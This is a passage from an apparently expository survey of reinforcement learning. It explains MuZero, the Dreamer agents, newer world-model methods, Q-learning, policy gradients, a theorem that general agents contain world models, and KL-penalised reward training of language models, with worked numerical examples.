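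Suppose move A has an average return of 0.5 and a policy probability of 0.2, and move B has an average return of 0.4 and a policy probability of 0.8. After ten simulations of each, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.81, so the search continues with B, which the policy favours. After 500 of each, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.47, so the search continues with A because the average returns now outweigh the policy.

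MuZero's model is trained on recorded games. The model starts from a recorded position and predicts five steps ahead, using the actions MuZero took in that game. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum of its errors in reward, value and policy. The reward target is the reward the game gave. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after them. The policy target is the share of visits each action received in the search. The policy therefore learns to imitate the search, and a better policy makes the next search more productive.

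MuZero matched the earlier program AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules of each game and MuZero had to learn them. MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. R2D2, the best model-free agent, scored 1,921% with almost twice as much experience.

The benefit of searching before a move varied between games. In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's exact rules in 10-second searches, although training had used searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, extra search improved scores only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and the policy network played well without search. Search still helped during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a comparable network by a standard model-free method without search, and it learned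 more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) separates these two functions of the search, selecting actions and producing targets for the policy. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, summarise its finding as that planning helps mainly by supplying better data and targets for training. They also trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three simple games and compared the model's predicted returns for various policies with the true returns. The predictions were less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data, which is the pattern that Suwandi's factor κ describes. The agents nevertheless played much better with search than without it. He and colleagues attribute this partly to the factor P(a) in the search score, which keeps the search close to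 actions for which the model is accurate.

### DreamerV3

Zidan and colleagues trace the modern form of training in imagination to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who showed in 2018 that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations that its own model generated. The Dreamer agents build on this approach. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published the third version, DreamerV3, in *Nature* in 2025 (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*).

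DreamerV3's world model compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the next code from the earlier ones and the agent's action. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. During training, a decoder reconstructs the observation from the code, so the code must retain most of the information in the observation.

The policy then trains on predicted codes. Starting from a recorded situation, it chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. A separate network, the critic, estimates the value of each state, including rewards beyond the sixteenth step. Training makes an action more likely if the return after it was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower. The trained policy acts without any search. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real environment, which supplies new data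 for the world model.

Much of the work on DreamerV3 went into finding one group of settings that suits every task. For example, it transforms numerical observations with the function sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into 6.9 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged. With the same settings, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks in eight domains. It outscored MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing. On 30 three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, it did better than two established agents trained on ten times as much experience.

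The best-known result comes from the video game *Minecraft*, in which a player has to obtain eleven other items in sequence, from a log to an iron pickaxe, before mining a diamond. DreamerV3 learned without human examples and received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode. All ten training runs found diamonds, each using a single GPU and about 1,400 hours of play. However, the researchers had simplified the controls so that a single action crafted an item and blocks broke within a few steps. In the normal game, breaking a block can mean holding a button down for 400 steps. A policy that chose randomly among 25 actions would do this with a probability of about 10^−560.

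Hafner and colleagues also found that performance depended mainly on the training signal from reconstructing observations, and much less on the signals from predicting rewards and values. Reconstruction is not necessary, since MuZero does without it. Reconstruction probably helps because every frame contains something to predict, while rewards are rare.

### Dreamer 4: a world model from recorded play

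DreamerV3 learned by acting in the game, an approach that would be unsafe or slow for many physical robots. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from a fixed collection of *Minecraft* recordings and did not act in the game until the final test. OpenAI had collected the 2,541 hours of play from paid players, recording video at 20 frames per second and every mouse and keyboard action. The model has 2 billion parameters, and training it took 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips.

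The first component is a tokenizer, which compresses video. It divides each frame into 960 patches and encodes them as 256 vectors of 32 numbers each, about 84 times fewer numbers than in the original image. In training, the researchers hid up to 90% of the patches at random and had the tokenizer reconstruct the whole frame.

The second component, the dynamics model, predicts the next compressed frame from the preceding frames and the player's actions. It learns by removing noise. If z₁ is the true compressed frame and z₀ is random noise, training mixes them in proportion τ,

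z = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁

and the network has to recover z₁ from z, the earlier frames and the actions. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in stages. Ordinary models of this kind need 64 or more passes through the network. Dreamer 4 needs four, because it also learns to take large steps, with the combined result of two half-sized steps as the target. It generates 21 frames per second on one GPU, slightly faster than the game runs.

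Each generated frame is an input for the next, so small flaws can grow. To limit this, the network predicts the clean frame itself, whereas most such models predict the difference between the frame and the noise. The researchers also add a little noise to past frames during generation, which makes the model less sensitive to flaws in the frames it has generated. The complete system scored 57 on a measure of how much generated videos differ statistically from real ones, compared with 124 when it used the conventional prediction target and 306 for the basic design the researchers started from.

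To test the dynamics model, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the model generated every frame in response to mouse and keyboard input. The player completed 14 tasks, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier *Minecraft* model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built.

### Dreamer 4: from prediction to reward

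Next, the researchers added small networks, called heads, that predict actions and rewards from the world model's internal state. They defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, and assigned a reward when the recording showed the player completing the task. The policy head learned to copy the players' actions for a given task (behavioural cloning), and the reward head learned to predict when the reward comes. The task is an input to these heads but not to the next-frame prediction, since the model might otherwise predict a diamond just because the task was to find one. The dynamics model also kept training on a representative sample of play, because training only on clips of successful players would have made its predictions too optimistic.

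In the last phase, the researchers froze the world model and trained only the policy head and a new value head. Each imagined sequence begins from a recorded situation. The policy head chooses the actions, the dynamics model predicts the frames, and the reward and value heads score them. An action's advantage is the return that followed it minus the value that the agent had expected. Training reduces the loss

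L = −½ mean⁺ ln π(a | s) + ½ mean⁻ ln π(a | s) + 0.3 mean KL(π ‖ π₀)

where mean⁺ is the average over steps with a positive or zero advantage and mean⁻ the average over those with a negative one. The first term makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and the second makes the others less likely. Only the sign of the advantage counts, so tasks with large returns do not dominate.

The last term is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy π moves away from the cloned policy π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the actions that π takes, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. For example, if π₀ gives two actions equal probability and π gives one of them 80%, the divergence is 0.19 and the penalty is 0.06. The penalty keeps the policy close to reasonable play, which also limits its opportunities to exploit errors in the world model.

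### The diamond test

Hafner and colleagues evaluated each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agents received only the screen image and used the normal mouse and keyboard controls, without the simplifications that DreamerV3 had. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stick | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
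|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch | 95.0 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 97.7 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model | 98.9 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 98.7 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, learned by imitating the play in 270,000 hours of online video, using actions that a separate model had inferred from the footage. Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth as much data. A later version of VPT obtained diamonds, but only after 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in the game itself.

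The other rows separate the effects of prediction and reward. A policy trained from scratch to copy players made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes. Starting from the pretrained world model raised this to 16.9%, before any reinforcement learning. Starting from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on far more images and text, gave 11.2%, so learning to predict the game's video prepared the policy for play better than broader pretraining did. The comparison with the policy trained from scratch is not perfectly controlled, because the world model learned from all the recorded play and that policy learned only from the parts relevant to the tasks.

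Reinforcement learning in imagination then raised the figure from 16.9% to 29.0%. It helped most with the hardest items and made no difference to easy ones such as sticks. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Only the agent with this training found diamonds, in 7 of the 1,000 episodes. If this agent and the cloned policy were equally likely to find diamonds, the chance that this agent would find all seven would be 1 in 128.

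The researchers also gave the agent a fixed list of 25 instructions to follow during the test: mine ten logs, make planks, make a crafting table, and so on until the diamond. Cloning from the world model produced an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with these instructions and 0.1% without them. VPT had no such instructions either, and the comparable agents without them also did much worse than Dreamer 4.

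The list of instructions matters because Dreamer 4 heavily discounts distant rewards. Its discount factor γ is 0.997 per step, so a reward 50 seconds away counts for 5% of its full value. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond, and a reward that far away counts for practically nothing. Reinforcement learning improved how the agent carried out each instruction, but the list supplied the plan for the whole task.

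The world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a place that has been out of view for longer may look different when the player returns. Inventory items are sometimes unclear or change without cause. Hafner and colleagues describe the model as far from a full copy of the game.

### Learning from video without action labels

The internet holds vast amounts of video, but almost none of it comes with a record of the actions behind it. Hafner and colleagues therefore tested how many hours of video with recorded actions a world model needs. They trained on all 2,541 hours of video but included the mouse and keyboard actions for only some of them. They measured how well the model predicted the effects of actions in new clips, on a scale where a model trained without any actions scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%.

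With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on a measure of pixel accuracy and 75% on a measure of structural similarity. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it reached 85% and 100%. The model therefore learned about the game mostly by watching, and a small labelled sample was enough to connect what it learned to the controls.

The connection also carried over to *Minecraft*'s two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, whose landscapes and materials differ from those of the main world. Although the researchers supplied actions only for the main world, the model reached 76% and 80% on the two measures in the other dimensions. It had seen unlabelled video of them, though, and an earlier model that had not seen such video generated them poorly.

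Whether this extends to real-world video is still uncertain. Hafner and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and people could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. The researchers did not train a robot policy inside the model, and they list pretraining on general internet video as future work.

### Results in 2026

Dong and colleagues use a world model more cautiously in robot learning. They argue that a policy trained on predicted experience inherits the model's errors and compounds them, so their agent, QWM, learns its policy and its action values Q only from real steps. It uses the world model just before acting. The policy proposes several actions, the model predicts the state after each, and the process repeats from the predicted states. An action's score is the average of its Q-value and a second estimate, the predicted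 reward plus λ times the value of the predicted next state.

The tests used a simulated robot arm rewarded only for completing the task. On four tasks, from lifting an object to assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it, QWM learned faster than strong model-free methods, including the one it was built on. Two leading model-based agents, TD-MPC2 and the MuZero descendant EfficientZero V2, had some success at lifting but none at the other three tasks with the same amount of training. QWM also improved learning from camera images overall, using a 5-billion-parameter video generator as its world model.

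The best settings gave the world model little influence. Looking two steps ahead generally worked better than looking one step ahead, but looking further exposed the search to more prediction errors. The best λ was 0.2. When there is no reward before the end, this gives an action's own Q-value a weight of 0.5 in the score, the values one step ahead a weight of 0.05 and those two steps ahead a weight of 0.01. The predictions mostly help choose between actions with similar Q-values. The search also takes time, which may rule it out for robots that must react quickly.

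*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to judge actions that an agent did not take in text-based environments. The agent is a language model with 4 billion parameters, and its only reward comes at the end of a task such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step it proposes several actions and carries out one. The world model predicts the text that would follow each proposed action, and a critic estimates the chance of success from that point. Training then adjusts the policy to favour the proposals with higher estimates. The final agent acts without the world model.

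With similar amounts of real interaction, this raised success from the 63.5% achieved by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to 87.5% on the household tasks of the ALFWorld benchmark, and from 39.3% to 52.9% on simulated science experiments. Improved versions of PPO did equally well on the household tasks, but the best of them scored 6.5 points lower on the science experiments.

Gao and colleagues also measured where the predictions fail. When the next observation followed from what the agent had already seen, the world model predicted it exactly in 99.7% of cases. When an action revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed drawer, it did so in 26%. More training could improve the model's guesses about what drawers usually contain, but an agent can only find out what is in a particular drawer by opening it.

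Planning many steps ahead remains difficult even when everything is visible. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2.1, from a family of video models that predict compressed representations instead of pixels, on sixteen robot tasks with twenty episodes each. The tasks took between 16 and 53 control steps to complete, but the model's predictions reliably distinguished good actions from random ones only five to ten steps ahead. The robot rarely succeeded when it planned entirely from predicted states after its first observation. Observing the real outcome after each step helped only a little, because new observations correct the estimate of the robot's position but do not increase how far ahead the model can rank actions.

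A series of nearby subgoals, taken from an expert's performance of the same task, helped most. Dreamer 4 had similar help from its list of 25 instructions, and Hafner and colleagues suggest discovering such intermediate goals automatically in future work.

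## Agents that build no explicit model

Model-free agents have no world model whose errors could mislead them. They still combine prediction with optimisation, because they predict their own future return and use those predictions to choose better actions.

### Q-learning

Q-learning is one of the most widely used model-free methods. After each real step it makes the same correction as Dyna-Q, but it has no world model to supply extra updates:

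Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β { r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) }

The expression in braces, called the prediction error, is the new estimate, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), minus the old one.

Suppose that in the parcel robot's two-step morning, γ is 0.9, β is 0.1, and Q for the short route is 9.0 points. If the route is clear, the robot earns 10 points and arrives early, which it values at 5.0, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 14.5. The prediction error is 5.5, and Q rises by a tenth of that, to 9.55. If the route is blocked, the new estimate is 0, and Q falls from 9.0 to 8.1.

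Over many mornings, the rises and falls balance when Q is 10.15. A clear morning then adds 0.435 and a blocked one subtracts 1.015, and since 70% of mornings are clear, the average change is zero. The Bellman equation gave the same value, but the robot has now found it without storing the probability 0.7. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Q-learning as a method of solving the Bellman equation from samples.

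Q-learning's update uses the best next action even if the agent then takes a different one, so the agent can learn the value of good behaviour while it explores. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) cites a 1992 proof by Watkins and Dayan that Q-learning finds the optimal policy if the agent keeps updating every action in every state. The proof also requires the step size to shrink over time. A table of values becomes impractical when there are many states, so modern versions estimate Q with a neural network, which the proof does not cover.

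### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here G is the return that followed the action, b is a baseline and α is the step size. Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇ ln π(a | s) makes action a more likely. The baseline is usually a learned prediction of the state's value, which makes G − b the action's advantage. As in Dreamer 4, the sign of the advantage determines whether the action becomes more or less likely.

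Suppose the robot has a single delivery to make and chooses each route half the time. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and takes the short route with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The baseline is the average score, 7.1. A successful trip by the short route scores 10, which is 2.9 above the baseline. The gradient is 0.5, so with α at 0.1, θ rises from 0 to 0.145 and the probability of the short route rises from 50% to 53.6%.

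Without a baseline, every successful trip by either route would make that route more likely, and the policy would swing back and forth. In this example the baseline cuts the variance of the updates to about a fifth. Subtracting the same number from every return leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the effects cancel out. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the same holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action.

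The policy-gradient method needs no transition probabilities. The probability of a whole sequence of events is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and only the policy's probabilities depend on its parameters θ. The environment's probabilities therefore drop out of the gradient of the logarithm, and the agent can estimate from experience alone how to improve. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the result also holds when the policy is a deep neural network. Developers use the same kind of update to train language models with reward.

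### A theorem about general agents

Neither method stores transition probabilities, but an agent might still have to learn them in some other form. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not have to, because the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour can emerge from interacting with it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) limits this claim by proving that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, an observer can calculate its environment's transition probabilities from its policy.

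The theorem concerns a fully observed environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as input instead of a reward, and its policy maps that goal and everything that has happened so far to an action.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n such subgoals, where n is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer.

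The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves it with a probability of at least 0.54. The agent has to meet this standard for every goal of depth n or less. The theorem assumes nothing about its training or internal design. The estimate P̂ that an observer can calculate from its policy then satisfies

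|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at n = 11 and 0.07 at n = 101. The error is also at most 0.07 for an agent that meets only the much lower standard of δ = 0.9, if it does so for goals of depth 901.

The bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the bound permits an error of 0.015, which is larger than P. Such an agent could treat something that happens once in a hundred attempts as impossible.

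### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an experimenter wants to know the chance that the short route is clear, and gives the robot a goal about its next 50 trips by that route. If the robot's first action is A, it succeeds if the route is clear on at most k of those trips, and if its first action is B, it succeeds if the route is clear on more than k. So the first action shows which outcome the robot is aiming for. The experimenter repeats this with different values of k, and the robot never has to make the trips.

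If the true chance is 0.7, the route will be clear on more than 34 trips with probability 0.57, and on more than 35 with probability 0.45. A perfect agent therefore switches from B to A at k = 35, and 35/50 gives the true value of 0.7. An agent with a δ of 0.1 has to switch at the same point. At k = 34, A would succeed with probability 0.43, which is less than 90% of 0.57. With a δ of 0.3, the agent could switch one step earlier or later, so the estimate would lie between 0.68 and 0.72.

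Each trip adds two subgoals, one for reaching the state and taking the action, and one for the outcome. The first action adds one more, so a goal with 50 trips has a depth of 101, and a depth of 11 allows only five trips. The goals have no deadline and the agent can always return for another trip, so its chance of success depends only on the transition probability.

The proof requires only that the agent be competent at this small set of goals. Richens and colleagues therefore suggest that learning a few simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to perform any task in the same environment. They say this may explain why large models develop abilities they were not specifically trained for.

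### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At n = 1 the bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues also proved that no other method of reading the policy does better for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not its probability of success. If every action in an environment has the same effect, any choice is optimal whether the chance of reaching the goal is 1% or 99%, so that chance cannot be inferred from the agent's choices. Goals with repeated trials avoid the problem because they make the agent compare the probability with a known number, such as 35 out of 50.

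According to Richens and colleagues, the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the disorder of its environment has a policy with no randomness. The theorem is reputed to prove the stronger claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. But a policy that takes the same action in every state has no randomness, and it contains no knowledge of the environment.

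### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10, 0.034 with depths up to 50 and 0.031 with depths up to 200. Deeper goals did not reduce the error further. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155, because the method could recover only what the agents had learned.

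All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, because a low average failure rate was enough in practice.

However, these agents were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from their training records and used them to plan, and the method recovered those estimates from the agents' choices. The experiment confirms that the extraction works, but it does not test whether model-free training produces a world model.

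### Random policies and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and that see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that can act at random might hide its knowledge by choosing between the two alternatives with equal probability. It would then have a success rate of 0.5 on every either-or goal, which is at least half of what the best agent could achieve. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and its bound is looser. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error at depth 101 is at most 0.12 instead of 0.07.

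The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even none of it, because the theorem's goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually complete the required trials without noticing, so it needs knowledge only for its first choice. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. An agent that saw nothing could not learn the probabilities from experience, so this part of the theorem describes what such competence would imply, not how an agent could acquire it.

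Cifuentes also found simpler goals that give more precise estimates. Suppose the robot would rather bet on three clear mornings in a row than on one blocked morning, but would rather bet on one blocked morning than on four clear mornings in a row. If the robot is a perfect agent, the chance of a blocked morning must be between 0.276 and 0.318. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals.

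Real agents are better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers each transition separately. It uses goals for which the best success an agent can achieve depends only on that transition's probability.

### When the environment changes

An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. A hidden condition determines which treatment works, and an experimenter gradually makes that condition more common. An optimal agent switches treatments when the two become equally good, so the experimenter can infer something about their effects from the point at which it switches. If an agent responds well to enough such changes, its behaviour determines an approximate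 causal model, which shows what causes what as well as what tends to happen.

This kind of adaptation requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. An agent that knows only that smoke and fire occur together can predict one from the other. If someone brings in a smoke machine, the agent also needs to know that smoke does not cause fire to avoid predicting a fire. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent can be optimal for every goal in their setting without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

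### AIQI, a universal agent without a world model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that seems to contradict the theorem. Like AIXI, AIQI is a theoretical agent, but it considers possible rules for predicting its own return rather than possible environments. It never predicts observations or simulates futures. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small probability τ, it acts at random instead.

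The agent can calculate each return only after a delay. If H is 4, it cannot calculate the return from step 10 until it receives the reward at step 13. AIQI therefore adds returns to its history only at intervals of at least H steps, so that each return is complete before the agent uses it in a prediction.

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value in every environment that meets the theorem's conditions. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, their proof guarantees a margin of 0.1 for an agent that explores on at most one step in 1,000. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can have this kind of guarantee across all computable environments for margins below 0.25. However, an agent that has fallen into a trap while exploring can still meet the standard, as with BayesExp.

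The proof also assumes that the rules AIQI considers include the correct one for predicting its own returns. This condition is circular, because those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. Theorists can meet the condition with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which no computer could implement.

AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose its data come from a courier who, after arriving early, returns the crate nine times in ten and tries the second parcel one time in ten. In those records the short route is worth 8.45 points and the long route 8.82, so AIQI would take the long route. But the short route is worth 10.15 if the agent always tries the second parcel after arriving early. A model-based agent could calculate this from the few times the courier tried it. Q-learning would find it too, because its update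 assumes the best next action. Kim and Lee constructed a similar case to prove that AIQI can fail in this way. AIXI, by contrast, finds the best policy from another agent's history whenever any agent could.

### One reward or many goals

AIQI does not contradict the theorem, because AIQI maximises a single reward and the theorem concerns agents that are competent at many different goals. An agent with a single reward needs only one good action for each situation, and many different environments can share the same best actions. Suppose an observer knows everything about the parcel robot's two-step task except how often the short route is clear. If the robot prefers that route, the observer can infer only that its chance of being clear is above about 0.61.

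In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information such a policy provides about its environment. They assumed that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely at first, and that the policy is optimal for one reward that depends on the state. Learning the policy then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies, and by symmetry each is optimal in an equal share of environments, so the policy provides about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so this is only about 0.02 bits for each.

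The number of goals therefore matters more than whether the designer calls the agent model-free. If AIQI's observations included a goal and its reward depended on achieving that goal, AIQI might become competent at many goals. If the theorem's other assumptions also held, the theorem would apply to AIQI, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from AIQI's choices.

### What the theorem leaves open

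An agent does not necessarily use the information that an observer can recover from its policy. Richens and colleagues say they do not prove that the agent plans with a world model. Levine makes a similar point about the causal theorem, which does not establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally. In principle, a huge table listing the right first action for every goal would contain the transition probabilities, although nothing in it would predict a next state. Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out how it chooses actions, and Richens and colleagues cite studies that found signs of planning in networks trained without an explicit model.

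Richens and colleagues also argue that their result removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since learning a world model is unavoidable, and favours agents with explicit models. This argument goes further than the theorem, which shows that a general agent must somehow acquire the information in a world model, but not whether learning it separately is easier than learning it as a by-product of reward training.

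Extracting a world model from a capable agent could help people check its plans, but the current method is practical only in small environments. An environment with only 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions to ask about, and a robot with a camera faces far more.

The theorem implies that no training method can produce an agent that is reliably competent at long sequences of goals in an environment if the environment is too complex, or the data too limited, for anyone to learn an accurate model of it. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents in such environments will have to keep learning as they act, at a pace limited by how quickly they can interact with the world.

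## Language models trained with reward

The leading AI systems of 2026 combine prediction and reward in a single network. Developers pretrain the network to predict text, then train it as a policy to increase its expected reward.

### From predictor to policy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining lowers the log loss of the model's predictions for the next token. The parcel robot's designer also lowered log loss, but with only twenty recorded trips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

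To write an answer, the system samples a token from the model's prediction, adds it to the text and repeats. The system already has the form of a reinforcement learning agent, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the model's probabilities as the policy. If the model writes a tool call, such as a search query or a command to run a program, software carries it out and adds the result to the text before the model continues.

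Pretraining supplies a prior over actions, meaning the probability of each action before any reward. This prior matters because reward can reinforce only what the policy produces. DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a policy choosing tokens at random would write a particular ten-token answer with a probability of about 10^−51, and training would practically never find anything to reinforce. A pretrained model that gives each token of that answer a probability of one half would write it about once in 1,000 attempts. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1* that their model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled it to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

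Dreamer 4's world model generated the experience that trained its policy. A language model can also predict what a command will return, because its training text includes many commands followed by their output, but the standard training methods run the command and use the real output. The model's knowledge of how the world responds implicitly affects the probability it gives each action. The model may also write out a prediction before it acts, but training does not directly reward the prediction's accuracy. In the terms used for earlier agents, this training is model-free, but it starts from a policy that has already learned a lot about the world.

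### The KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when developers maximise reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. In practice, the model's writing becomes repetitive and less fluent. This would happen even with a perfect reward, because nothing in the objective favours variety.

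The usual remedy is the KL penalty, which also kept Dreamer 4's policy close to human play. The objective becomes

J(π) = E{ r(x) } − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a complete answer, r(x) its reward, π the policy and π₀ the pretrained model. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify moving a given distance from π₀.

This objective has an exact solution. Writing out the expectation and the divergence gives

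J(π) = Σ π(x) { r(x) − β ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ) }

Since r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / ( π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) )

The product π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, makes it one:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

With this definition, the objective simplifies to

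J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. A is wrong, while B and C are both right, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
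| A | 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 2.92, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The model now answers correctly 76% of the time instead of 30%. B is still twice as likely as C, because equal rewards multiply both by the same factor.

The optimum has an expected reward of 0.76 and a divergence of 0.45, so J is 0.54. The unchanged base model has a J of 0.30. A policy that always gave answer B would get the full reward of 1, but its divergence would be 1.61, so its J would be 0.20, lower than the base model's. The optimum depends heavily on β. The wrong answer would have a probability of 59% at β = 2 and about 0.01% at β = 0.1.

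If a fourth answer had a base probability of zero, it would stay at zero whatever its reward, because the exponential factor would be multiplying zero. Real networks give every token some probability, however small, but in practice reward can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces in training. Researchers disagree about whether reward training creates new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

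### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret this solution as Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. A likelihood is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example meets this condition and leaves π* unchanged, because exp(r(x)/β) and Z shrink by the same factor. The likelihoods are then 1 for the two right answers and exp(−2), or 0.135, for the wrong one.

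Suppose the base model keeps generating answers, and a filter passes every right answer and 13.5% of the wrong ones. The answers that pass will have exactly the probabilities in the table's last column. A developer could therefore sample from π* without further training, using about 2.5 attempts for each accepted answer. Reward training changes the network so that it produces such answers directly.

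Solomonoff's predictor updates on observations from the environment, whereas the evidence here is a reward from a measure that developers chose. The posterior therefore gives more weight to answers that score well on that measure, which may not be the true or useful ones.

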